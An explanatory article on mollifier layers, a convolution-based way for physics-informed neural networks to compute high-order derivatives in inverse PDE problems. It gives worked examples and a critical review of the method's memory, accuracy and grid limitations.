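# Mollifier layers: a neural-network method for inverse partial differential equations

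## What was published and the problem it addresses

A mollifier layer is a component for neural networks that infer the hidden quantities in a physical equation from measurements. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a computer tunes until the function's output meets some goal. Here the goal involves the output's derivatives, which measure how fast it changes across space or time. These are usually computed by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule of calculus through every layer of the network and repeats the process for each further order of derivative. *Mollifier Layers* (Bhartari, Vinayak and Shenoy, 2025) replaces this with one operation at the network's output, a local average taken with a fixed, smooth, bump-shaped function (the mollifier) and its derivatives.

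The group works on DNA and wanted to know the speeds of the chemical reactions that help determine which stretches of DNA in a cell nucleus are active. Nobody can read those speeds directly from a microscope image. The layer is not specific to biology, and the preprint also includes tests on heat flow and on a simple equation of motion with an unknown force.

### Publication

Vivek Shenoy, the senior author, is a professor of materials science and engineering at the University of Pennsylvania. The first authors are Vinayak Vinayak, a doctoral candidate in the same department, and Ananyae Kumar Bhartari, who earned a master's degree in scientific computing at the university. The three posted the preprint on 16 May 2025.

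The peer-reviewed version of *Mollifier Layers* (Vinayak, Bhartari and Shenoy, 2026) came out in 2026 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). It has the same abstract as the preprint but lists the first two authors in the opposite order. TMLR has no issues or volumes because it publishes each paper as soon as its review is complete. Its editors had accepted this one by 15 March, when the journal's digest listed it among new certifications (TMLR, 2026).

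The "Journal to Conference" certification is for work that the reviewers and the responsible editor think suitable for a major machine-learning conference. According to TMLR's *Accepted papers* page, it gives authors the chance to present at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. Authors have to request a place, under the rules on the NeurIPS site.

Penn Engineering then announced the work on 1 May 2026 in *AI Method Tackles One of Science's Hardest Math Problems* (2026), which gave NeurIPS 2026 as the venue for the presentation. The conference is scheduled for 6 to 12 December in Sydney and 9 to 13 December in Atlanta and Paris, and 64 TMLR papers are spread across the three sites (NeurIPS, 2026).

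The contribution is a numerical technique, although that headline is easy to misread as saying that the team settled a single open question. Inverse partial differential equations are a class of problems that engineers and scientists meet every day, some easy and some very hard. The preprint does contain a theorem that bounds the error of the smoothed derivatives, but its proof combines two results that Diego Murio and colleagues published in 1998.

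The "AI" in the headline is a small neural network, not a chatbot. It is trained from scratch on one problem, so each new plate or microscope image needs its own training run. In the preprint's main tests, the networks with a mollifier layer took between 2 and 49 minutes to train and used at most a quarter of a gigabyte of memory.

### Forward and inverse problems

The temperature at each point of a flat metal plate with a heater somewhere under it can be written as *u*(*x*, *y*). The derivative of *u* in the *x* direction is the slope of the temperature, or how many degrees it gains per centimetre to the right. The second derivative is the rate at which that slope changes, or the curvature. The Laplacian, written ∇²*u*, is the sum of the second derivatives in the two directions. It is negative where a point is hotter than the average of its immediate surroundings and positive where it is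 colder.

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates a quantity to its rates of change in space and time. For the plate it is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \lambda \nabla^2 u + m .$$

The left side is the speed at which a point warms up. On the right, *m* is the heat that the heater supplies there, and λ is the diffusivity, a property of the material that governs how readily heat spreads. A hot spot has a negative Laplacian, so the first term cools it, and it cools faster when λ is large. After a while the two terms balance and the temperature stops changing. This steady state is the version that Bhartari and colleagues use as a test:

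$$0 = \lambda(x,y)\,\nabla^2 u(x,y) + m(x,y) .$$

In the *forward problem*, somebody knows λ, the heater and the temperature along the edges, and computes the temperature everywhere else. Engineers normally use such an equation this way, and have had reliable methods for doing so for decades. In the *inverse problem*, somebody knows the heater and has measured the temperature, and wants to find λ, perhaps because the plate has a flaw that conducts badly. Bhartari and colleagues mention materials science, geophysics and biomedical imaging as fields where inverse problems matter. In the university's announcement, Shenoy compares solving an inverse problem to looking at the ripples in a pond and working out where the pebble fell.

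What makes the plate a demanding example is that λ may differ from point to point. The unknown is then a whole map and not a single number. (Where the conductivity of a real plate varies, the full law of heat flow has one more term, which multiplies the slope of the conductivity by the slope of *u*. The preprint's equation leaves it out, and that makes λ easier to isolate.)

The traditional approach is to guess a map of λ, solve the forward problem with it, compare the computed temperatures with the measured ones, correct the guess, and repeat. Each round requires solving the PDE in full, and a λ that varies over short distances requires a fine grid and many rounds.

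### Why the answer can be ambiguous or unstable

In principle, mapping the plate's diffusivity takes only one division per point. Rearranging the steady-state equation gives λ = −*m*/∇²*u*, so a point with a heat supply of 2 and a Laplacian of −4 has a diffusivity of 0.5.

Inverse problems are often *ill-posed*. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and a small change in the data changes the solution only a little. The forward problem for the plate meets all three conditions, but the inverse problem can fail the last two.

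Even in ordinary cases, λ may not be unique. If the heater's output *m* is also unknown, doubling both *m* and λ leaves the equation satisfied by the same temperatures, so even perfect temperature measurements cannot distinguish the two cases. Where the plate has no heater under it, *m* is zero and the steady temperature has a Laplacian of zero, so the equation becomes 0 = λ × 0, which every λ satisfies. Sparse measurements add to the ambiguity because many temperature surfaces with different curvatures fit the same few readings.

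The growth of small errors is the more relevant difficulty here, and it can be severe. Suppose the plate is a square with sides of length 1, and its true temperature is sin(π*x*) sin(π*y*), which peaks at 1 in the middle. The Laplacian at the peak is −2π², about −19.7. The heater is chosen so that the true λ is 1 everywhere. The measurement adds an error of 0.01 sin(20π*x*), a ripple with a height of 1 per cent of the peak temperature and a wavelength of a tenth of the plate's width. The ripple would be hard to see on a plot of the temperature.

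Differentiating a sine wave twice multiplies its height by the square of its spatial frequency, here (20π)², or about 3,950. The ripple in the Laplacian has a height of about 39.5, twice the true value. Near the middle of the plate, the division gives a λ of about 1/3 on the crests of the ripple and about −1 in its troughs. A negative diffusivity would mean that heat flows from cold to hot. In between, the Laplacian passes through zero and the estimate of λ grows without bound. Halving the wavelength of the ripple would quadruple the error in the Laplacian.

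Simply dividing raw measurements can give wildly wrong answers, so every workable method adds an assumption to rule them out, most often that the true field is smooth. This is called regularisation.

### How a physics-informed network attacks the problem

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is trained both to fit data and to satisfy a known equation. Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis described the approach for forward and inverse problems in a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Computational Physics*.

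The network takes a position (and a time, if the problem has one) as its input. For an inverse problem it has two outputs: an estimate of the measured quantity, written û, and an estimate of the hidden parameter, written λ̂. The trained network is thus a pair of continuous maps that a user can query at any point. Bhartari and colleagues write the equation in a general form,

$$u_t + D[u,\lambda] = 0 ,$$

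where *u<sub>t</sub>* is the rate of change in time and *D* stands for whatever combination of spatial derivatives and parameters the problem calls for. Putting the network's own estimates into the left side gives the residual,

$$\hat f = \hat u_t + D[\hat u,\hat\lambda] ,$$

which would be zero everywhere if the estimates satisfied the equation perfectly. For the steady plate, the residual is just λ̂∇²û + *m*.

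Training then minimises the sum of two errors. The *data loss* is the mean squared mismatch with the measurements:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\left|\hat u(t^i,x^i)-u(t^i,x^i)\right|^2 .$$

The *PDE loss* is the mean squared residual:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_f = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_f}\left|\hat f(t^j,x^j)\right|^2 .$$

Here *N<sub>u</sub>* is the number of points with a measurement, and *N<sub>f</sub>* is the number of points at which the computer checks the equation. The two can differ because the computer can check the equation at points without a measurement. In the preprint, the team first set them equal, with a measurement at every grid point, and later tried the harder case with measurements at only a tenth of the points.

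In each training step, the computer evaluates û and λ̂ at the chosen points, computes the derivatives of û that the equation needs, and forms the two losses. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the total loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A run consists of many thousands of such steps. The method is attractive because it needs no separate PDE solver and no loop of forward solutions.

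Nobody has measured λ, so λ̂ does not appear in the data loss. It appears only in the PDE loss, where it multiplies a derivative of û. If λ were a single number for the whole plate, this would be a tight constraint, because that number would have to make the curvature match the heater's pattern everywhere. But λ is free to vary, so almost any û will satisfy the equation if λ̂ equals −*m*/∇²û at each point. The data loss is of limited help because it compares temperatures and not curvatures, and the rippled surface from the worked case would have a very low data loss. Keeping the estimate near the truth therefore depends on computing the derivatives accurately and on the tendency of neural networks to produce smooth outputs.

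Several groups have tried to improve PINNs on inverse problems in other ways. Bayesian PINNs start from a prior probability for each possible value of the parameter and return a range of uncertainty, but they need a lot of sampling. PINNverse treats the search for λ as a constrained optimisation, and H-PINN builds Hadamard's conditions into the training. Bhartari and colleagues point out that all of these methods still get their derivatives from nested automatic differentiation. The mollifier layer keeps the two losses and changes only how the computer obtains û and its derivatives. It can damp a ripple like the one on the plate, but it cannot recover a diffusivity where there is no heater, because the measurements there contain no information about it.

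Bhartari told Penn Engineering that the team first blamed the design of the network, and concluded only after much adjusting that the repeated differentiation was the bottleneck.

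## Why high-order derivatives are hard for physics-informed networks

Automatic differentiation supplies the derivatives in the PDE loss. The computer records every elementary operation as it evaluates the network, then applies the chain rule to them one at a time. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) stresses that this is different from estimating a slope from two nearby values of the function, and rates automatic differentiation as accurate as deriving the formula for the slope symbolically.

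### A second derivative on a tiny network

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output:

$$\hat u(x) = v\,\tanh(wx) .$$

The first layer multiplies the input *x* by the weight *w* and applies tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The second layer multiplies the result by the weight *v* to give the output û. With *w* = 2, *v* = 3 and *x* = 0.5, the computer calculates *z* = *wx* = 1, then *a* = tanh(1) = 0.7616, then û = *va* = 2.285. It stores these results in a graph that links each result to the values it was calculated from.

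To find the slope of û, the computer goes backwards through the graph and multiplies the local slopes. Because *v* is 3, û changes 3 times as fast as *a*. The slope of tanh is 1 − *a*², so *a* changes 0.420 times as fast as *z*, and *z* changes twice as fast as *x*. The slope of û is therefore 3 × 0.420 × 2 = 2.52.

The second derivative is the slope of that slope. The first slope, 2.52, was calculated as *v*(1 − *a*²)*w*, which also depends on *x* because *a* does. To differentiate it, the software records the backward pass as additional operations and applies the chain rule to them. The derivative of 1 − *a*² with respect to *a* is −2*a*, or −1.523. The chain then returns through the original graph, which contributes the derivative of tanh again (0.420) and the factor *w* (2). Multiplying these by *vw* = 6 gives 6 × (−1.523) × 0.420 × 2 = −7.68.

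In nested automatic differentiation, the second pass needs the results of both the first pass and the original evaluation, so all of them have to stay in memory. A third derivative requires another pass through everything stored for the second. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator* that if one evaluation of the network takes *L* operations, the graph for a derivative of order *k* has size about 2<sup>*k*−1</sup>*L*, which is 2*L* for a second derivative and 8*L* for a fourth.

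Equations in two spatial coordinates also need more passes. One backward pass gives both slopes, but each slope then needs its own pass to get the second derivative in that coordinate, so a Laplacian takes three. The equation for DNA in the preprint contains the Laplacian of a quantity that itself contains a Laplacian. Computing this in the straightforward way takes six passes, and the later ones run through the records of the earlier ones.

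### Derivatives for the equation and gradients for training

All the derivatives so far have been with respect to the input *x*, with the weights held fixed. The PDE loss requires these, but training also requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, with *x* held fixed. In the tiny network, û changes by 0.762 per unit of *v* and by 0.630 per unit of *w*. A single backward pass computes such a derivative for every weight, and software such as PyTorch was built mainly for that purpose.

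With data loss alone, this one pass is enough. With the PDE loss, the computer must first find the input derivatives and then differentiate them with respect to the weights. If the equation contains a second derivative, the training gradient for *w* includes the rate at which that derivative, here −7.68, changes with *w*. This rate is about −3.95. An equation of order *k* therefore takes *k* + 1 rounds of differentiation, the last with respect to the weights.

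*Automatic Differentiation from Scratch* (Tahimi, 2026) follows both kinds of derivative through a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers of three units and 22 weights, trained on the equation *y*′ + *y* = 0. PyTorch records the backward pass only if the programmer sets an option. Without it, PyTorch still computes the slope *y*′ correctly, but it treats the slope as a constant when computing the training gradient and gives no error message. The gradient for one of the 22 weights then changes from −0.562 to +0.061, so training moves that weight in the wrong direction.

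Each further round also differentiates tanh once more, so the activation function (the curve that each unit applies to its input) must have enough continuous derivatives. Hoshisashi, Phelan and Barucca (2026) state in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* that an equation of order *k* needs a network with *k* continuous derivatives, and that training in practice calls for an activation with *k* + 1. Tanh has infinitely many. ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones, has a kink at zero and fails the condition even for *k* = 1. Bhartari and colleagues used tanh in their PINNs for heat flow and DNA, but ReLU in the one for the equation of motion. The slope of the ReLU network can jump wherever a unit's input crosses zero, and no method of differentiation would remove the jumps.

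### What the PDE loss costs in memory and time

Bhartari and colleagues measured their PINN's peak memory on three problems, first with the data loss alone and then with the PDE loss added. The Langevin equation is the equation of motion with an unknown force, and the reaction–diffusion equation is the model of DNA.

| Equation | Highest derivative | Data loss only | With PDE loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
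| Langevin | first | 0.17 GB | 0.21 GB | 1.2 |
| Heat | second | 0.8 GB | 1.2 GB | 1.5 |
| Reaction–diffusion | fourth | 0.4 GB | 2.7 GB | 6.8 |

The ratios rise with the order of the equation, as the doubling rule predicts, but the rows differ in more than order, so the ratios don't measure the rule cleanly. The Langevin network had seven layers of 1,000 units and used batches of 200 points. At PyTorch's default precision, its weights and the optimiser's records of them take about 0.1 GB, which the PDE loss does not change, so the ratio for that row was bound to be small. The heat and reaction–diffusion networks both had ten layers of 250 units and used batches of 2,500 points, yet with data loss alone one used twice as much memory as the other. The preprint does not explain why. Still, it is hard to see what besides the derivatives could have added 2.3 GB to the reaction–diffusion run.

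Other groups have found the same pattern on other equations. For a three-dimensional heat problem, *FlashPDE* (2026) reports 0.82 GB for the network's stored results and a peak of 16.4 GB once the software had built the three second derivatives. In *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Mikulski and Uhl (2026) trained a PINN on a fourth-order equation for the bending of a thin plate. Training needed 4.51 GB with nested automatic differentiation and 0.82 GB with differences between nearby outputs. Tahimi's rule of thumb predicts a milder increase, with a first derivative taking twice the memory of ordinary training and a second taking three times. But it treats every added record as equal in size, when the records actually grow, and this matters more at higher orders.

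The 2.7 GB is less than a quarter of the memory on the 12 GB graphics card that Mikulski and Uhl used. Memory becomes an obstacle with finer grids, larger networks or a third dimension, as in the *FlashPDE* case.

Bhartari and colleagues varied the depth of the PINN from 7 to 15 layers on the reaction–diffusion problem. Training with both losses took significantly longer than training with the data loss alone, and the gap widened as they added layers. They present this as a case of computing time growing more than proportionally with depth, but the gap would also widen if both times were strictly proportional to depth. For example, if training took 1 minute per layer with the data loss and 5 minutes per layer with both, the gap would grow from 28 minutes at 7 layers to 60 minutes at 15. In the analysis by Shi and colleagues, the amount of computation is proportional to the number of layers,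 for layers of equal width, and grows exponentially with the order of the derivative.

Chickering (2024), in *A Quasilinear Algorithm for Computing Higher-Order Derivatives of Deep Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, timed a forward and a backward pass through a network with three hidden layers of 24 units, averaging 100 runs for each derivative order. The time rose exponentially with the order. Chickering's theoretical bound is much steeper than the doubling rule because it counts all the high-order derivatives with respect to the weights, which a PINN never needs. Adding processors does not solve the problem, since each round of differentiation must finish before the next can start. Chickering puts the practical limit for ordinary PINN training at three or four derivatives, so the reaction–diffusion equation is close to that limit.

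### An exact derivative of the wrong function

The extra computation that nested automatic differentiation requires is well documented, but the claim that it is inaccurate has weaker support. Up to rounding, automatic differentiation is exact for the function that the network represents. For example, the second derivative of 3 tanh(2*x*) at *x* = 0.5 is −7.68, and every correct method has to return that number. Bhartari and colleagues write in their abstract that nested automatic differentiation "produces inaccurate high-order derivatives", which is mistaken if taken literally. Whether the network's derivatives match those of the true field depends on the fit.

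Suppose the true field is sin(*x*) and a trained network represents sin(*x*) + 0.001 sin(100*x*), where the second term is a small ripple. The network is never off by more than 0.001, and its mean squared error is about 0.0000005. But each differentiation multiplies the ripple's height by 100, so the error reaches 0.1 in the first derivative, 10 in the second, 1,000 in the third and 100,000 in the fourth, while the derivatives of the true field never exceed 1. Automatic differentiation reproduces these errors because the ripple is part of the function being differentiated.

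The ripple in the metal plate's temperature came from measurement error, but a ripple in the fit can arise even from perfect measurements, because the data loss compares values only at the measured points. The function sin(100*x*) is zero at every multiple of π/100, or about 0.031, so measurements taken only at those points would not detect it. The errors in the derivatives are just as large if the true field contains the ripple and the network leaves it out. Neural networks tend to fit broad features first and often miss fine ones, which the preprint mentions as a reason for poor results on noisy signals.

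The PDE loss may not reveal such errors either, because λ̂ can adjust to fit a wrong derivative, as it could on the plate. Similarly, Hoshisashi and colleagues point out that when an equation's solution must also meet conditions on its slope, such as never being negative, a PINN can reach a small residual and still violate them.

Bhartari and colleagues write in the preprint that nested differentiation is susceptible to rounding errors from repeated gradient operations. As evidence, they cite a PINN whose Laplacian had a correlation of only 0.21 with the true one. Penn Engineering's announcement instead compares nested differentiation to zooming in repeatedly on the slope of a jagged line, where each step can magnify the noise. This analogy describes an error in the network's fit rather than a rounding error, because a jagged line has wildly varying derivatives even if a computer calculates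 them with unlimited precision.

### Is rounding large enough?

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so arithmetic can introduce rounding errors. *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (2022) gives the largest relative error of one addition or multiplication as about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision, the usual choice for neural networks, and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision.

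A rough upper estimate of the rounding error in the preprint's reaction–diffusion network is 0.06 per cent. Each unit adds up 250 products and there are ten layers, so a value passes through about 2,500 roundings. If they all erred in the same direction, the total would be 0.015 per cent, and differentiating twice makes the chain of calculations about four times as long. A correlation of 0.21 implies a far larger error. If the error is unrelated to the true Laplacian, it must be about 4.7 times as large as the Laplacian itself, or nearly 8,000 times the estimate. A misfit could produce an error that large if it were a ripple with 1 per cent of the field's height and about 22 times finer than the field's own pattern.

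The estimate leaves out cancellation, where the rounding explanation is most likely to hold. When a computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers, the leading digits cancel and mostly rounding error remains. Daněk and Pospíšil (2024) give an example in *Challenges in automatic differentiation and numerical integration in physics-informed neural networks modelling*. They write the polynomial (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1)² as a difference of two squares divided by a constant δ. Algebraically, δ drops out, but in double precision the program returns zero for every *x* once δ reaches 225,000. Automatic differentiation follows the program's arithmetic, so it has the same problem.

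A milder loss of precision can occur inside a PINN. The slope of tanh at *z* = 10 is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, but in single precision tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1 and the computed slope is zero. Tahimi warns that units in this flat range can give noisy or vanishing gradients, and recommends double precision. The derivatives of û should usually suffer little, though, because a unit with almost no slope contributes almost nothing to them unless very large weights multiply that slope.

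Mikulski and Uhl trained the same PINN on the fourth-order plate ten times in single precision and ten times in double, with nested automatic differentiation throughout. The average error in the solution was 0.0523 per cent in single precision and 0.0477 per cent in double, a difference within the scatter between runs. Double precision makes each rounding error some 500 million times smaller, so it should have cut the error in the solution drastically if rounding had been the main source.

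This is strong evidence against rounding as a general explanation for the difficulty of fourth-order PINNs, but it does not settle the preprint's case. The plate was a forward problem with no noisy data or hidden parameter, and its network had four hidden layers instead of the preprint's ten. Precision did matter in *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (2026), where switching to double precision cut the error on a second-order equation about tenfold. The paper attributes this to the optimiser, which estimates the curvature of the loss by subtracting one gradient from another and so suffers from cancellation. Bhartari and colleagues trained with Adam, which does no such subtraction.

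Faulty code can also produce wrong derivatives. The usual code differentiates the sum of the outputs at all points in a batch, which gives the correct derivative at each point only if the points do not affect one another. Mikulski and Uhl show that this method fails without warning in networks that normalise values across the batch or let points influence each other through attention. The preprint's PINN normalises each point separately, so this cannot explain the 0.21. The preprint also tests PINNsFormer, which uses attention, so its derivatives are worth checking.

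### How to tell rounding from misfit

The test that takes the least compute is to keep the trained weights of the PINN that gave the poor Laplacian and compute the Laplacian once in single and once in double precision. If rounding in this calculation caused the error, the two maps will differ by about as much as the single-precision map differs from the truth. If the network's fit caused it, the two maps will be nearly the same and both wrong. Rounding might also have led training to poor weights, so a full training run in double precision should follow.

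It would also help to check the fit directly by subtracting the true field, which is known in synthetic tests, from û. If misfit is the explanation, the Laplacian of this small difference should account for nearly all of the error in the Laplacian. The preprint contains neither comparison. Until someone makes them, misfit is the more likely explanation, given the sizes involved and the result for the plate.

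The preprint's main comparison, between native and mollified networks, cannot show whether an improvement comes from removing nested differentiation or from smoothing the output, because a mollifier layer does both. To separate the two effects, one could train a network with smoothed output but compute its derivatives by nested automatic differentiation. If its Laplacian were as good as the mollified network's, the gain in accuracy would come from the smoothing, and avoiding nested differentiation would only reduce memory use and computation time.

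## How a mollifier layer computes derivatives

A mollifier layer takes the network's raw output, *g*, and replaces the value at each point with a weighted average of the values nearby. The computer compares the averaged field, *u*, with the measurements. Applying a different set of fixed weights to the same raw values gives a derivative of *u*.

### Friedrichs's mollifiers

The German-American mathematician Kurt Otto Friedrichs introduced mollifiers in a 1944 paper on differential operators. Mathematicians had two ways of extending a differential operator to functions too rough to differentiate in the ordinary way, such as a function with a corner, where the slope has no single value. Friedrichs proved that the two ways agree. His proof replaces the rough function with a smooth one, whose value at each point is an average of the original over a small neighbourhood, and then shrinks the neighbourhood.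 Sergei Sobolev had used the same device in 1938. According to the mathematician Peter Lax, the name is partly a pun on the nickname of Donald Flanders, a colleague whom Friedrichs had asked for a good English word. Flanders's friends called him "Moll", after Defoe's heroine.

In the examples in Wikipedia's *Cutoff function*, mollification turns a corner into a gentle bend and a sudden jump into a steep slope, while the rest of the function stays close to the original.

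The standard choice of weights is the bump

$$\eta(x)=\frac{1}{0.444}\,e^{-1/(1-x^2)}\quad\text{for } |x|<1,\qquad \eta(x)=0\quad\text{elsewhere}.$$

The exponential is e⁻¹, or about 0.368, at the centre and falls to 0.005 at *x* = 0.9. As *x* approaches 1, the exponent goes to minus infinity, so the curve and all its derivatives reach zero and the curve joins the flat line outside smoothly. A Gaussian is just as smooth but never reaches zero, so an average taken with it would involve every point of the domain. Dividing the exponential by the area under it between −1 and 1, about 0.444, gives the bump a total weight of one.

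Replacing η(*x*) with η(*x*/*R*)/*R* gives the kernel a radius *R*. Dividing by *R* makes a narrower bump taller, which keeps its total weight at one. In two dimensions, *x* becomes the distance from the centre, η(*x*/*R*) is divided by *R*² instead of *R*, and the constant is 0.467 instead of 0.444.

### Averaging by convolution

Convolution is the operation of sliding the kernel along a function and taking the weighted average at every position. In a formula,

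$$u(x)=(g*\eta)(x)=\int g(y)\,\eta(x-y)\,dy .$$

Centre the kernel on *x*, multiply *g* at each nearby point *y* by the kernel's height there, and add up the products.

On a computer, the integral becomes a sum over grid points. If the kernel's radius is three grid steps, the kernel covers seven points and is zero at the two outermost. The other five weights, scaled to sum to one, are 0.123, 0.241, 0.273, 0.241 and 0.123. If *g* is 1 at a single grid point and 0 everywhere else, *u* is a hump that peaks at 0.273. If *g* is constant, *u* is the same constant.

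### Moving the derivative onto the kernel

The slope of *u* is the derivative of the integral with respect to *x*. In the integral, *x* occurs only inside η(*x* − *y*), because *g*(*y*) depends on *y* alone. The derivative therefore acts only on the kernel:

$$u'(x)=\frac{d}{dx}\int g(y)\,\eta(x-y)\,dy=\int g(y)\,\eta'(x-y)\,dy .$$

Taking the derivative inside the integral needs some justification. The slope of η estimated from two points a distance ε apart differs from the true slope by at most ε/2 times the largest value of η″. That bound is the same for every *y*, and the kernel is zero outside a finite interval, so the error in the whole integral vanishes as ε shrinks. The argument uses only the smoothness of η, and can be repeated for η′, η″ and so on. After *n* rounds it gives

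$$\frac{d^n}{dx^n}(g*\eta)=g*\eta^{(n)} .$$

The derivatives of the bump are known in closed form. For *R* = 1 they begin

$$\eta'(x)=\frac{-2x}{(1-x^2)^2}\,\eta(x),\qquad \eta''(x)=\frac{6x^4-2}{(1-x^2)^4}\,\eta(x).$$

A programmer can work out the derivatives of the mollifier η once, before training. Penn Engineering describes the layer as smoothing the signal before measuring how it changes. A convolution with η″ smooths the signal and takes its second derivative in one step.

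The proof does not require *g* to have a derivative. The Langevin network in the preprint uses ReLU units, so its raw output has many corners, but the convolution of that output with the bump has derivatives of every order.

Where *g* has derivatives, integration by parts shows that *g* \* η″ equals *g*″ \* η, so the layer's second derivative is a local average of the second derivative of *g*. For the network 3 tanh(2*x*) at *x* = 0.5, nested automatic differentiation gives −7.68, and convolution with a kernel of radius 0.2 gives about −7.57. Both values are correct, because the first is the second derivative of *g* and the other is the second derivative of the smoothed function *u*.

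Smoothing the output and then differentiating it by the chain rule would give the same second derivative as convolving the output with η″, apart from rounding and the error of the grid sum, because a given smoothed field has only one second derivative. In an experiment to separate the effect of smoothing from that of avoiding nested differentiation, any gain in accuracy would therefore have to come from the smoothing, unless rounding is larger than the evidence suggests.

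### One training step

For the steady metal plate, whose equation is 0 = λ∇²*u* + *m*, the procedure is as follows.

1. Before training, choose a grid and a radius. Compute one table of weights from η and another from its Laplacian ∇²η, with one entry for each grid point under the kernel.
2. Evaluate the network once at every grid point. This gives the raw field *g* and the estimated diffusivity λ̂.
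3. Slide the first table across *g* to get *u*, and the second across the same *g* to get ∇²*u*.
4. Compare *u* with the measured temperatures for the data loss, and average the square of λ̂∇²*u* + *m* for the PDE loss.
5. Find the gradient of the total loss with respect to each network weight, and adjust the weights.

The Laplacian is a sum of two second derivatives, but it takes only one convolution because the computer can add the two kernels beforehand. Other equations need different kernels. For example, Bhartari and colleagues include a small forward problem, *u*′ + *u* = 0, that needs only η and η′.

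Step 5 still uses automatic differentiation. Each value of *u* is a fixed weighted sum of values of *g*, so the gradient passes back through the same weights. If the loss rises by 2 per unit of *u* at some point, and a neighbour's *g* enters that *u* with a weight of 0.241, then the gradient for that *g* receives a contribution of 2 × 0.241 = 0.482. The software adds up these contributions at every grid point, from *u* and from its derivatives, and then makes one backward pass through the network. The mollifier layer removes only the automatic differentiation with respect to position, and it has no adjustable weights.

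Training compares the measurements with the averaged output *u*, not with the network's raw output *g*. It can therefore leave fine ripples in *g* that the averaging cancels, so anyone who uses the trained network has to keep the mollifier layer attached and read off *u*.

### The error of the grid sum

The derivative identity is exact for integrals, and a sum over a coarse grid can depart from it badly. The obvious way to make the table of weights is to evaluate the formula for η′ or η″ at each grid point and multiply by the grid spacing. Applying such weights to three simple functions, on a one-dimensional grid with a spacing of 0.1, gives these results at *x* = 0:

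| Function *g* | Quantity | Correct value | 7 points | 11 points | 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | slope | 1 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 1 | second derivative | 0 | −46.4 | −7.8 | 0.59 |
| *x*² | second derivative | 2 | −1.11 | 0.29 | 2.50 |

The first derivatives are tolerable, but the second derivatives are useless at 7 and 11 points and still poor at 21. A second derivative depends on the difference between values at the middle of a neighbourhood and values near its edge, so η″ is negative near the centre and positive further out. For the standard bump, the positive part lies entirely beyond 0.76*R*. A seven-point grid has points at 0, *R*/3, 2*R*/3 and *R* on each side, so it misses the positive part and produces an average with its sign reversed.

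A simple repair is to weight each grid point by the integral of η″ over its cell, which equals η′ at the cell's right edge minus η′ at its left edge. These differences cancel when added up, so a constant function yields exactly zero. With seven points, *x*² yields 2.46 instead of 2, and dividing all the weights by 1.23 corrects this.

Bhartari and colleagues use a seven-point kernel to show how kernel size translates into radius on all three of their grids. The appendix with the kernel formulas does not specify how the formulas become weights, so their code may well avoid the problem. Their accuracy scores could not rule it out, because the scores are correlations, which scale and offset do not affect. On a plate with the temperature sin(π*x*) sin(π*y*), the true Laplacian is −2π² times the temperature, so weights that only averaged the field and flipped its sign would score 1. Anyone who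 reimplements the layer should first test it on a constant and a parabola.

### Where the memory is saved

The reaction–diffusion network has 2,500 units and uses batches of 2,500 points, so storing one number per unit for each point takes 25 megabytes. A forward pass stores several such sets for the backward pass, and computing a fourth derivative by nested differentiation makes the graph about eight times as large.

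With a mollifier layer, the computational graph contains only the operations of the network and the convolutions. Each derivative, whatever its order, adds one field of 2,500 numbers, or 10 kilobytes. Computing it with a 7 by 7 table of weights takes 49 multiplications per grid point, compared with more than 500,000 for one pass through the network. The number of multiplications in the convolution doesn't grow with the order of the derivative or the depth of the network.

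The measured savings follow this pattern, but they are larger than it can explain. The peak memory of the PINNs in the preprint was:

| Equation | Native, data loss only | Native, both losses | Mollified, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | 0.17 GB | 0.21 GB | 0.16 GB |
| Heat | 0.8 GB | 1.2 GB | 0.24 GB |
| Reaction–diffusion | 0.4 GB | 2.7 GB | 0.23 GB |

A mollified network with both losses does everything the native network does with the data loss alone, and then convolves the output. At the same batch size, it should therefore use slightly more memory than the native network in the table's first column. It used less in every row, and less than a third as much for the heat equation, so some other difference between the runs must have contributed to the reduction. For the reaction–diffusion equation, removing the nested derivatives accounts for a drop from 2.7 GB to about 0.4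 GB, a factor of nearly seven, while the table shows a factor of twelve.

### What the method gives up

An ordinary PINN can check its equation at any point. Many implementations draw a fresh set of random points for each training step, and these need not be near one another. A mollifier layer needs the values of *g* around each point. On a full grid this requires no extra evaluations, since neighbouring points share them. For an isolated point in the plane, the layer would need the network evaluated at every position where the kernel has weight. A round kernel with a radius of three grid steps has 25 such positions, so checking 2,500 scattered points would take up to 62,500 evaluations. The records of those evaluations would take more memory than the eightfold graph of a nested fourth derivative.

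The preprint describes drawing points at random from a predefined grid. The layer can work with these points, but the computer must also evaluate each point's neighbours, and the saving shrinks as the selection becomes sparser. Measurements between grid points also need interpolation.

The grid spacing also has to be regular if the whole domain is to use one table of weights. On an uneven grid, the distances to the neighbours vary from point to point, so the weights do too. Each neighbour's weight would also have to be scaled by the area the neighbour represents. A programmer could compute a separate table for every point, but this would use more memory and complicate the code.

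Near the edge of the domain, part of the kernel extends past the boundary. Convolution software often fills the missing values with zeros, which would create a false sharp drop at the edge of the plate. On a 50 by 50 grid with the seven-point kernel, this affects the two outermost rows on every side, or 15 per cent of the points. Bhartari and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation is limited near boundaries and on grids whose spacing differs by direction. Since the network is a formula, one remedy would be to evaluate it slightly beyond the edge, although no data constrain it there.

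Regular grids also become impractical as the number of coordinates grows. A grid with 50 points per side has 2,500 points in two dimensions, 125,000 in three and over 15 billion in six. *STDE++* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for high-dimensional equations, which a mollifier layer cannot replace.

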